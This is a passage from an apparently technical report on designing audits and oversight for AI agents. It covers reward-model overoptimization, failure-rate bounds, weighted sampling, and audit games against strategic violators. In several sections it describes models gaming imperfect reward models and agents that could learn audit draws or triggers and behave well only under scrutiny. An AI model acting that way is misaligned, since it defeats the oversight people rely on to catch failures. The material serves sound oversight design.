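Suppose the original agents would write a particular reply once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it although it deserves the same score as the others. With β = 1, an error of two points raises its probability to about seven in a million. The firm could leave such replies unlabeled and never notice. With β = 0.1, the value in the Anthropic-dataset test, an error of one point raises the probability to about 2 percent, and an error of two points raises it to 99.8 percent. Real training may stop short of this optimum, partly because it can only reinforce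 replies it happens to sample. But the calculation shows how fast the value of coverage rises as training gets stronger.

The firm can also keep its agents away from replies it hasn't measured. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys methods that keep a model close to the region where the reward model had plenty of training data, or that estimate the reward model's uncertainty and flag unreliable scores. In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues train on a pessimistic score, which is the estimate minus a margin for error. In the example with 100 kinds of reply, subtracting two standard deviations from every score cuts the chance that the poorly measured kind ranks first from 31 percent to about 2 percent, without any extra labels. However, the agents will also avoid unfamiliar replies that are better, and the method fails if the firm underestimates its uncertainty.

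A firm that trains its agents lightly and keeps them close to the originals should therefore favor the prediction-averaged design or Han and colleagues' version of it. Heavy optimization strengthens the case for broad coverage, especially if the firm can label only once. If it can label in rounds, it can train for a while and then label replies that the new agents write, since overrated replies will be common among them. This takes fewer labels than covering everything in advance.

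### Signs that a query rule is failing

The most basic test of a selection rule is whether it beats spending the same number of labels on randomly chosen pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for DPO with new labels collected during training, using four models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges in place of people. The rule it tested picked the prompts on which the model's replies were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implied difference in score. This rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long.

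That result is evidence against only one selection rule, picking the largest differences, which is close to the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend. Random selection is also harder to beat when the pairs come from the current model, because they already reflect what it writes. Even so, a firm should want evidence that a rule beats random selection on the firm's own data before paying for it.

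Comparing the query rule with random selection requires several training runs, because an average can hide the rule's main benefit, which is that results vary less between runs. With Gemma-2B, the most fragile model that Oh and colleagues tested, random selection under one judge lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs. Some of those runs collapsed. The query rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The rule never produced a meaningful gain in win rate, but a firm that trains only once might reasonably pay to avoid a collapse.

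A firm comparing selection rules also needs a large enough test set. Suppose it trains one reward model on selected pairs and another on random pairs, then checks both on the same 400 fresh comparisons. If the models disagree on 40 comparisons and the first is right on 24 of those, its accuracy is 2 percentage points higher. The standard error of that difference is 1.6 points, so the firm has learned very little about which rule is better.

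The labeled pairs can't also serve as the test set, because the rule chose them for being unusual. The firm should set aside some random pairs from the original agents and some from the trained ones. If the reward model agrees with staff on 75 percent of 200 old pairs and 60 percent of 200 new ones, the drop is more than three times its standard error. The agents may have moved beyond what the labels cover, or the new replies may be harder to tell apart, since even a perfect reward model would match only 62 percent of choices between replies half a point apart. Having two people label the same pairs would help to separate these explanations, because people would also disagree with each other more if the new replies were harder to tell apart.

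During training, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring the KL divergence, the reward model's accuracy and calibration on held-out comparisons, and examples with extreme scores. Reading the 20 highest-scoring replies each day would probably have exposed the apologies. A rising win rate doesn't show that the model is improving if the same judge supplied the training labels. In Oh and colleagues' tests with a weak judge, some models won more than 90 percent of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

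The firm should also look at the pairs the rule selects. Optimal designs tend to select pairs with large feature differences, so they can fill the budget with pairs in which one draft is garbled or off topic. If staff agree on 95 percent of the selected pairs, each of those labels provides less than a fifth as much information as a label on a close call.

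## Auditing a sample to estimate or bound a failure rate

Once the firm's agents are in use, a customer or a regulator may ask how often they fail. The firm can answer by auditing a sample of past records, in six steps:

1. Define the population of records, such as every action the agents took in March.
2. State the claim that the audit must support, such as "fewer than 1 percent of these actions failed."
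3. Choose an inclusion probability for every record.
4. Draw the sample at random with those probabilities.
5. Review every record in the sample.
6. Compute the estimate or bound, using the probabilities from step 3.

The result holds only for the population in step 1. *ASSERT* (2026), which audits AI systems with generated conversations, notes that adding conversations reduces uncertainty only about the kinds of conversation its test design can produce. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives an extreme example with two models that stand in for laboratory tests. Their audited error rates on ordinary data were nearly the same, at 24.7 and 25.2 percent, but when the workflow used them to select designs, one never failed and the other always did. The firm should therefore sample its agents' actual work rather than their behavior on test prompts.

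Staff also have to decide on the claim and the sampling plan before they see results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies audits of filters, such as the searches that decide which documents lawyers read in a court case. Its framework forbids using the same labels both to improve a filter and to certify it. Likewise, if the firm repairs its agents after an audit, it needs fresh records to certify the repaired version.

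The claim in step 2 could be an estimate of the overall rate ("about 0.7 percent of actions failed"), an upper bound on that rate ("fewer than 1 percent failed"), or an upper bound on the rate in each category ("fewer than 1 percent failed in each of our ten categories"). Supporting each of these claims takes a very different number of reviews.

### When staff find no failures

If the failure rate is p, n independent random reviews all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the firm needs enough clean reviews that a rate of p or more would produce such a result at most 5 percent of the time:

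(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 percent, this gives 299 reviews. Solving for p shows that n clean reviews support a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean reviews, which is the firm's entire oversight budget for a month.

Agents well under the limit can easily fail this audit. If their true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, they have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 reviews without a failure. Even at 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. One failure in 299 reviews raises the bound to about 1.6 percent, but it isn't evidence that the true rate is above 1 percent. The firm could instead decide in advance to review 473 records and allow one failure. Passing that audit would also support the 1 percent claim, and agents with a true rate of 0.1 percent would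 pass 92 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they miss a fifth of them, a true rate of 1 percent looks like 0.8 percent, and the firm needs 373 clean reviews instead of 299.

### The price of a bound for every category

A good overall result can hide a high failure rate in one subgroup. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers a deployment that is allowed to fail at most 5 percent of the time. An auditor reviews 400 random tasks and certifies the system if no more than 11 fail. One subgroup makes up 1 percent of tasks and fails 15 percent of the time, while everything else fails 2 percent of the time. The system has an 85 percent chance of passing, because the sample contains only about four tasks from the subgroup.

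By deVadoss's calculation, certifying the subgroup requires auditing 312 of its tasks, and a purely random audit would have to cover 31,200 tasks to include that many. An auditor who can identify the subgroup beforehand can sample it directly and audit only 312 tasks.

Suppose the firm wants to certify that the failure rate in each of its ten categories is below 1 percent. If staff review 299 records per category and certify every category in which they find no failures, a category with a true rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly certified. If all ten categories had that rate, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 40 percent.

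To keep the joint risk at 5 percent, the firm can allow each category a tenth of it, or 0.5 percent. The chance that at least one certificate is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5 percent. Each category then needs ln 0.005 / ln 0.99, or 528 clean reviews, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also calculate. That makes 5,280 reviews in all. (Unlike the splits based on variance, this one is even, because every category has the same limit.)

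The per-category guarantee therefore requires nearly 18 times as many reviews as the overall bound. A factor of ten comes from sampling every category separately. The remaining factor of 1.8 is needed only if the firm wants to be able to certify some categories when others fail. If it will certify either all ten as below 1 percent or none of them, 299 clean reviews in each are enough, because a false claim would require a category with a failure rate of 1 percent or more to pass all 299 of its reviews, which has less than a 5 percent chance of happening.

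The all-or-nothing claim requires fewer reviews but is harder to establish. If the agents fail once in a thousand actions in every category, the chance that all 2,990 reviews find no failures is only 5 percent. With 528 reviews per category and separate certificates, the same agents would earn about six of the ten certificates.

### Reweighting a risk-targeted sample

Reviewing the riskiest-looking records finds more failures, but the share of failures in such a sample isn't the agents' failure rate.

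Say a risk score flags 5,000 of the day's 100,000 actions. Flagged actions fail 10 percent of the time and the rest fail 0.2 percent of the time, so there are 690 failures and the true rate is 0.69 percent. If staff review 800 flagged actions and 200 others, they will find about 80 failures in 1,000 reviews, a raw rate of 8 percent, which is almost twelve times the true rate.

Weighting each reviewed record by one over its inclusion probability π removes the bias. A flagged action here has π = 800/5,000, so each one reviewed represents 6.25 actions. An unflagged action has π = 200/95,000, so each one reviewed represents 475. Each failure in the population adds 1/π to the weighted count with probability π and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. The average weighted count is therefore the true number of failures.

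The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate is the weighted count of failures in the sample divided by the total number of records. The survey-data package *svylearn* (2026) defaults to the Hájek estimate, which divides by the sum of the sample's weights instead.

The repair has a cost in variance. On two days out of three, staff would find no failures among the 200 unflagged actions, and the estimate would be about 0.5 percent. A single failure there would push it up by almost half a percentage point. Here is how four ways of choosing the 1,000 reviews compare:

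| Flagged / unflagged reviews | Failures found, on average | Raw rate | Standard deviation of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 7 | 0.69% | 0.26 points |
| 261 / 739 | 28 | 2.8% | 0.18 points |
| 800 / 200 | 80 | 8.0% | 0.30 points |
| 1,000 / 0 | 100 | 10% | No valid estimate |

The split in the second row has the lowest variance. Moderate targeting gives a more precise estimate than random selection, but heavy targeting gives a less precise one, even though staff find far more failures.

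The same problem affects tests that make failures artificially common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that reweighted estimates vary widely when a few failures carry most of the weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) addresses this by mixing some random draws into the targeted ones. If a tenth of the draws are random, no record's weight can be more than ten times what it would be in a fully random sample.

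Pinterest has run a weighted audit daily for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a language model labels the sample. To monitor how much uneven weights reduce precision, the company reports an effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

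For the 800 / 200 audit this formula gives about 221, which is too low, since the audit is as precise as about 740 random reviews. The formula does not account for most failures occurring among the records with small weights.

Weighting also can't correct wrong labels. Dobi and colleagues show that false alarms distort the estimate most when violations are rare. If 0.1 percent of views are violations and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1 percent of acceptable views, about half of the measured violations are false alarms. The firm can correct for this if it knows the labeler's error rates, which it should estimate from a random part of the same sample.

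### Records with no chance of selection

If staff review only flagged actions, unflagged actions have an inclusion probability of zero, and no weighting of the reviewed actions can account for them. Suppose staff reviewed all 5,000 flagged actions out of 100,000 and found 500 failures. The overall failure rate could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 95.5 percent, according to the bounds that Choi and colleagues give for unaudited outputs.

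Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that better statistics can't narrow this range. Two versions of the day could have identical flagged actions, while every unflagged action is fine in one and a failure in the other. Staff would see the same evidence in both, so any method that gives a low bound in the first would give the same bound in the second, where it would be badly wrong. To rule out the second version, the firm must either review unflagged actions or make an assumption about them.

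Pinterest's system adds a small constant to every risk score, so that every listed item has some chance of selection, and assigns a typical score to new content that lacks one. Neither step helps with records missing from the list. In elections, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) notes that efficient audits can lose their guarantee when the listed batch sizes are wrong by a fraction about as large as the winning margin. At the firm, an agent that crashes before writing to its log similarly leaves a record missing. Staff could look for missing records by comparing the payment log with the bank statement.

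### Repeated failures and single catastrophes

Suppose the firm reviews a random 2 percent of its records. If a fault causes 200 failures, staff will see at least one with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. If one agent commits a single catastrophic act, they have a 2 percent chance of seeing it. The overall failure rate in the second case is also tiny, so the firm could truthfully report an excellent audit result.

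Paul Christiano (2021) separates these cases in *Low Stakes Alignment* by defining when stakes are low. Stakes are low when no handful of decisions matters much by itself, so only average behavior matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If something goes wrong, people can correct the system before the damage becomes serious.

In the formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can change the total value, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, relative to a well-aligned system, to at most a constant times ρk√T, so that the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. But this goal means little if ρk, the damage a system can do before retraining, is as large as the total value at stake.

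If the firm audits a 2 percent random sample, it takes 50 failures on average for staff to review one. If each failure costs 100 dollars, a new fault does about 5,000 dollars of damage before anyone sees it, plus any further damage before the firm fixes it. The firm may find that acceptable, but if each failure could bankrupt it, the audit comes too late even if it eventually finds one.

No sampling plan can reliably rule out rare failures with only a few reviews. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit that can usually rule out m or more failures among N unreviewed records must review on the order of N/m of them. With a 5 percent chance of each kind of error, ruling out even one failure requires reviewing at least 90 percent of the records on average. To guard against a single catastrophic failure, the firm has to rely on reviewing dangerous actions before they take effect.

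Sampling works well for detecting a widespread decline. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose asking researchers at AI companies to explain work that AI did for them, to check that somebody still understands it. If 25 percent of projects would fail, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 99 percent of the time. If 5 percent would fail, it would take 90 audits to reach the same confidence. Bodkin et al. suggest using signs of risk to choose which projects to audit for rarer problems, while keeping some random or stratified audits to track trends.

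Christiano also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Staff could review many of those changes and mark every one as harmless, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

### Discovery sampling and election audits

Financial auditors use the zero-failure calculation, which they call discovery sampling. According to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, auditors expect a large inventory to comply with the rules, inspect a representative sample, and often act if they find even one defect. This method suits rules that should almost never be broken, such as a ban on agents sending customer passwords by email. It works poorly for ordinary mistakes, since some will always turn up.

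*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) reports the first live uses of risk-limiting audits and notes that almost any sizable audit of hand-marked ballots will find discrepancies. A few miscounted ballots rarely change who won, so these audits test whether the reported outcome is correct.

In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* describes this as a recount that stops once there is strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the result. Otherwise, officials keep counting, if necessary until they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the procedure fails to correct a wrong outcome. *Auditing Elections* explains that a 5 percent limit means at least a 95 percent chance of a full count whenever that count would show a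 different winner.

This is a worst-case standard, because the limit holds whatever the true votes were. A small sample can still be enough when the result isn't close. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) calculated that if the reported margins in the 2016 US presidential election were right, a 1 percent sample with a 5 percent risk limit would have had at least a 99 percent chance of confirming the outcome in 42 states.

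The firm could treat "fewer than 1 percent of actions failed" as its reported outcome and keep reviewing actions until the evidence is strong. But the election guarantee relies on a full count as a fallback, and the firm can't review every action. If its oversight budget runs out first, it would instead have to withdraw the claim, and perhaps suspend the agents too. The audit also checks only the reported outcome, so it may miss a single catastrophic act, just as an election audit may miss a single altered ballot.

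### Stopping early and auditing continuously

An audit that can stop at any time needs different statistics from one with a fixed size. Suppose staff start again whenever a batch of 299 contains a failure, and certify the agents after the first clean batch. At a true failure rate of 1 percent, they would issue a false certificate within five attempts 22 percent of the time, and if they kept going they would be certain to issue one eventually.

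Statisticians can avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. They start with an imaginary dollar and bet against the claim that the failure rate is at least 1 percent. Each clean review multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1 percent, the average multiplier is 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. So if the claim is true, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, and staff can check it after every review and stop when it reaches that amount. This takes 332 clean reviews instead of 299, and each failure adds about 254 more.

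*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to look for a failing category. The auditor may choose each case in light of earlier results. Because the auditor is deliberately looking for failures, the results can't give an average failure rate, but they can give strong evidence that some sufficiently common group of cases falls below a performance threshold, sometimes after only 20 observations. Passing the audit is weaker evidence. It shows that all such groups meet the threshold only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found one that didn't. The firm may therefore need only a few targeted reviews to refute a per-category guarantee that would take thousands to establish.

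The audits so far count failures, but the firm may also want to know whether it has seen every kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a failure unlike any seen before. A classic estimate of this chance, the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of reviews. If staff have seen four kinds of failure exactly once each in 1,000 reviews, the estimate is 0.4 percent. The paper's bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, and on real coding sessions it was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. A low bound does not rule out a new kind of failure that is very rare and very harmful.

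Each new version of the agents also needs its own audit, and the errors accumulate. In simulations by deVadoss, a system went through 24 rounds of certification, and about 30 percent of its versions had a failure rate at the limit. Using the same test every round produced at least one false certificate in 23 percent of runs. Halving the allowed risk each round cut this to 1 percent, but only 21 percent of the acceptable versions passed.

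*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines targeted and random review for a system that runs continuously. People check every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-check a random share of the rest. The threshold is adjusted to keep the share of errors that escape review at a chosen level, for example 10 percent. With that target and a 2 percent spot-check rate, each error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 44 steps, because it stands for about 50 similar errors. Each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by a tenth of a step. The threshold settles where about 10 percent of errors escape review.

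Gibbs and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual and target shares is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the step size, γ is the spot-check share and n is the expected number of errors. With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, the gap is at most one percentage point when n is 7,000, but when n is 70 the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The method also counts all errors equally, so the firm could meet its 10 percent target even if the errors it missed were the most serious.

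## Auditing people or systems that can react

The sampling plans so far assume that failures don't change in response to audits. That is reasonable for a software bug, but not for a person who gains from breaking the rules. Suppose a contractor sends the firm three invoices a week, for equipment, travel and supplies, and could pad one of them. Padding brings in $1,000 on the equipment invoice, $400 on travel or $100 on supplies. If staff catch it, the contractor loses $2,000, which includes paying the money back. Staff have time to audit one invoice every two weeks.

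Suppose all of last year's padding was in equipment invoices. An allocation based on that record spends every audit on equipment, so each equipment invoice has a 50 percent chance of being audited. Padding an equipment invoice now gains the contractor 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 on average, while padding a travel invoice gains 4 at no risk. If staff later discover the travel padding and move all their audits to travel, padding an equipment invoice gains 10 again. The record always shows how the contractor responded to the previous allocation.

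*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Police stations either kept sobriety checkpoints at the best location or rotated them among three locations. Rotation reduced night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, because drivers learned about them and responded. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that half of the checks should take place on roads that had less crime before the campaign. They note that concentrating on the worst location may still work in a short campaign, since offenders need time to realize that it has started.

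### Committing to probabilities

Economists call this kind of problem a Stackelberg game. The auditor first commits to an audit probability for each category, anticipating the violator's best response. The violator then sees those probabilities and chooses that response.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, defend the pessimistic assumption that violators know the policy. They argue that people can learn a policy by watching it and that some organizations publish theirs. They also appeal to the computer security principle that a protection should work even when everyone knows how it operates.

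The individual draw does have to stay secret. If the firm announced that it would audit equipment every second week, the contractor could gain 10 in one week and 4 in the next, an average of 7. Random draws can hold the average to 2 with the same number of audits. *Blindfold* (2026) cites a similar result by Gans and Holden that random oversight deters a payoff-maximizing AI agent only if the agent can't learn the draw before it acts.

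Commitment also keeps audits going once the contractor is honest, when they find nothing and staff will want to stop. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem in a game between a "solver" model that answers questions and an "auditor" model that decides whether to check the answers. Stronger penalties make the solver behave better, which gives the auditor less reason to check. In the basic version of the game, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because the auditor does better by not checking an honest solver, and the solver does better by misbehaving when it isn't checked.

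### The equalizing rule

The average payoff from a violation in category k is gₖ − pₖF, where gₖ is the violator's gain, pₖ is the audit probability and F is the penalty. The firm wants to make the largest of these payoffs, u, as small as its oversight budget allows.

To keep the payoff in category k down to u, the firm needs pₖ to be at least (gₖ − u)/F. Any higher probability would use up audits without lowering the maximum. A category with a gain below u needs no audits at all. The rule is therefore

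pₖ = (gₖ − u)/F if gₖ is above u, and 0 otherwise

The firm then lowers u until the probabilities add up to its budget. If it audits only equipment and travel, the probabilities add up to (10 − u)/20 + (4 − u)/20. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives u = 2, with probabilities of 0.4 for equipment and 0.1 for travel. Padding a supplies invoice brings only 1, which is less than u, so the firm can leave supplies unaudited.

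| Allocation | Equipment | Travel | Supplies | Best remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 2 |
| In proportion to gain | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| Fitted to last year's violations | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Even split | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 6.7 |
| Supplies only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |

The worst-category criterion equalizes variances for the same reason, but here the firm equalizes the violator's payoff.

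A contractor who cares only about money will still cheat for an average gain of 2. The firm would need (10 + 4 + 1)/20 = 0.75 audits a week to bring the best remaining gain to zero. Half an audit a week is enough only if honesty is worth at least 2 a week to the contractor for some other reason, such as the hope of future contracts.

### Choosing the punishment as well

The firm could instead raise the penalty from 20 to 30, and then half an audit per week would remove all the gain. In the formula, a higher penalty fully substitutes for more audits and appears to require no extra resources.

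Blocki and colleagues use the example of a hospital whose employees may open patient records without a good reason. The hospital can audit one of n records and also chooses a punishment level. The threat of punishment harms the hospital even if nobody breaks the rules, because fear makes a workplace less productive. For each record, they compute the best policy under which the employee would choose that record, and then pick the best of the n policies.

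They prove that, apart from some edge cases, every other record in such a policy either gets no audits or is exactly as attractive to the employee as the chosen one. If an audited record were less attractive, the hospital could do better by moving some of that record's audit probability elsewhere. This is the same equalizing rule, except that the hospital also chooses the punishment.

The calculation is harder than in the contractor example because the expected punishment is the product of two quantities that the hospital controls. Searching for the best punishment level by repeatedly halving the range can fail, since the hospital's result may rise and fall several times as punishment increases. Blocki and colleagues avoid this by sorting the records by how attractive they are. Only records above some cutoff need audits, so there are at most n cutoffs to try. The method gets as close to the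 best policy as the hospital wants in a reasonable time.

A firm usually has several auditors, each qualified to check only some things. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to this case. If only two people can audit finance records and each can do one audit a day, the daily audit probabilities for those records can't add up to more than two. The firm can always turn probabilities that meet such limits into random daily assignments.

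### Planning for the worst equilibrium

At the equalized probabilities, the contractor gains equally from padding equipment or travel. If travel fraud also gets the firm into trouble with the tax authority, the firm would much rather the contractor pad equipment. Blocki and colleagues assume that the contractor breaks such ties in the auditor's favor. A cautious firm could avoid relying on that assumption by auditing travel with probability 0.11 and equipment with probability 0.39, which makes padding equipment slightly more attractive to the contractor (2.2 against 1.8).

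Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, build this caution into their model of an agency that pays many applicants according to what each one reports. One example is the US program that gives monthly cash only to people who claim less than 2,000 dollars in countable assets. An equilibrium is a pattern of reports in which no applicant could do better by reporting something else. When a policy allows several equilibria, Das and colleagues judge it by the one that is worst for the agency.

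A false claim k pays pay(k) and carries a penalty pen(k). If the agency audits such claims with probability (pay(k) − u)/pen(k), they yield u on average. Applicants whose honest payment is above u therefore tell the truth, and those whose honest payment is below u make a false claim that yields u.

Under this standard, a best policy may not exist. In one of their examples, an honest low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2 and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the agency audits high claims with probability p, lying pays 2 − 4p on average, which equals the honest payment when p is 1/4. At exactly 1/4, everyone with a low claim might lie, and the agency's utility would be 1/4. Just above 1/4, everyone tells the truth and the utility is almost 15/8. The agency can get closer to 15/8 by moving p closer to 1/4, but it can never reach it.

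Their algorithm therefore looks for a policy within a small chosen margin of the best possible value:

1. Pick the lowest type of applicant who will tell the truth, and the false claim that everyone below that type will make.
2. Set the audit probability for that claim so that it yields u, and make every other false claim slightly less attractive.
3. Try u near each end of the range that keeps this pattern in place. The agency's utility changes linearly in between, so no value in the middle can beat both ends.
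4. Repeat for every such pair and keep the policy with the highest utility.

With m types of applicant, the running time grows with m², as does the time needed just to read the inputs. The candidate policies don't depend on how common each type is. An agency that doesn't know those shares can learn over many rounds which candidate works best, and its average loss per round relative to the best fixed policy shrinks toward zero.

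### A budget that is too small

When the number of audits is fixed, each violator's chance of being audited falls as more people violate, which can remove the incentive to comply. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the highest claim pays 1,500 dollars, the next highest pays 1,200 and the penalty is 3,000. If everyone makes the highest claim, 100 audits give each person a 10 percent chance of an audit and an expected penalty of 300 dollars. This equals the extra payment from the highest claim, so nobody gains by switching to an honest lower claim.

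Das and colleagues prove that below such a threshold, everyone making the highest claim is an equilibrium under any policy that stays within the budget. The agency can then do no better than to spend all its audits on that claim. Above the threshold, another m² search finds the best policy. They also show how to minimize the largest gain from a false report, the goal in the contractor example, by reducing the gain from the most profitable false claims first until the budget runs out.

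### Does it help to react to reports?

The agency could wait for the week's claims before it sets the probabilities. Das and colleagues show that waiting brings no advantage when audits have a price but no fixed limit and two conditions hold. First, there must be so many applicants that no single claim noticeably changes the overall pattern. Second, penalties must not grow proportionally faster than payments. If one claim pays twice as much as another, for example, its penalty can be at most twice as large. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed fee meets the second condition.

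Applicants care only about the audit probabilities they end up facing, so any equilibrium under a policy that reacts to claims is also an equilibrium under some fixed set of probabilities. A reacting policy could still rule out bad equilibria by threatening to audit everyone when the claims look wrong, but under these conditions a fixed policy can get arbitrarily close to the same result.

The contractor example doesn't meet the first condition, because the whole pattern consists of one contractor's invoices. The result also covers only a single round. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies providers who run AI models for others over many rounds, with an auditor who can check more often after suspicious signals. In one example, signals of moderate quality cut the required baseline audit rate from 0.370 to 0.145. A firm with repeat contractors and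 useful warning signs should therefore adjust its audit rate based on their past behavior.

### Gains, penalties and learning

The equalizing rule depends on the violator's gains, which the firm has to guess. If the true gain from padding a travel invoice is 8, the equalized probabilities leave the violator a gain of 6 on that invoice, while the correct probabilities (0.3 and 0.2) would leave 4. The mistaken policy is then only slightly better than an even split.

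The firm must also be able to collect the penalty. If the contractor can lose at most 5, it still gains 7.5 with half an audit per week, and 5 even if the firm audits every equipment invoice. Das and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the penalty is at least as large as the payment. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies limited sanctions against a company that can change its conduct after each one, so that the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring can produce more cases without reducing harm. When people must confirm what an AI monitor flags, its false alarms can matter as much as how intensively it searches.

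Violators may also respond in ways that a one-round model misses. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) audited vendors of illegal fish in Chile and found that predictable schedules worked less well, which fits the model. But very frequent audits also worked less well because they helped vendors learn how to avoid fines, whereas in the model extra audits never hurt.

The firm should still use what it knows to set unequal audit probabilities, and leave only the final selection to chance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimate that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though they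 note that its information about the plants was poor. One likely reason targeting worked here but failed in Rajasthan is that drivers can take another road to avoid a check, while a dirty plant can't easily escape a targeted inspection.

### When the errors are accidental

If there is no opponent, planning audits as if there were one recovers much less money. Suppose the contractor is honest but careless, and overcharges by 10 on 1 percent of equipment invoices, by 4 on 5 percent of travel invoices and by 1 on 60 percent of supplies invoices. An audit recovers an average of 0.1 on equipment, 0.2 on travel and 0.6 on supplies. Spending every audit on supplies recovers 0.30 a week, five times the 0.06 recovered with the equalized probabilities.

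The supplies-only allocation also leaves a dishonest contractor a gain of 10, compared with 2 under the equalized allocation. If the firm's loss from fraud equals the contractor's average gain, the equalized allocation is better when the chance of dishonesty exceeds about 3 percent. This comparison applies the expected-harm criterion by assigning a probability to the contractor being dishonest, so the firm does not have to assume that all contractors are dishonest or that none are.

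The equalized allocation never selects supplies invoices, so the firm would need a small random sample of them to learn their error rate. Staff would also have to separate mistakes from fraud before applying the penalty. Das and colleagues use a model in which no one makes honest mistakes and audits always reveal the truth, and they leave imperfect audits to future work.

### Does a trained model behave like a strategic violator?

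Agarwal and colleagues say that a model in training has an incentive to do something only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In their game, the solver is balanced between good and bad behavior when the audit probability equals the solver's benefit from misbehaving divided by the difference between reward and punishment. This is the equalizing rule with u = 0.

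That rule treats a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50 and a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5 as identical. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this equivalence on a language model with under two billion parameters. They trained it against an imperfect reward model and audited a random share of its answers, replacing the score with a more trusted one and fining the model for points that the trusted score didn't support. With rare, severe fines, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2 percent of the time, barely more than the 66.6 percent without audits. With frequent, mild fines, they preferred the trained model's answers 71.4 percent of the time.

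Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how training works. When fines are rare and huge, a few answers dominate each update, which makes the updates noisy. More frequent audits also put more trusted scores into training, although a run with audits and no fines improved the result only a little. A firm that audits during training should therefore prefer many small corrections to a few large ones, even though a calculating violator would respond the same way to both.

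They also compared random audits with audits triggered by a suspicious score. The two were about equally effective per audit, but the share of answers that triggered an audit rose from 5 to 8.2 percent as the model changed. They found only weak evidence that the model had adapted to the trigger. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining triggered audits with random ones, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

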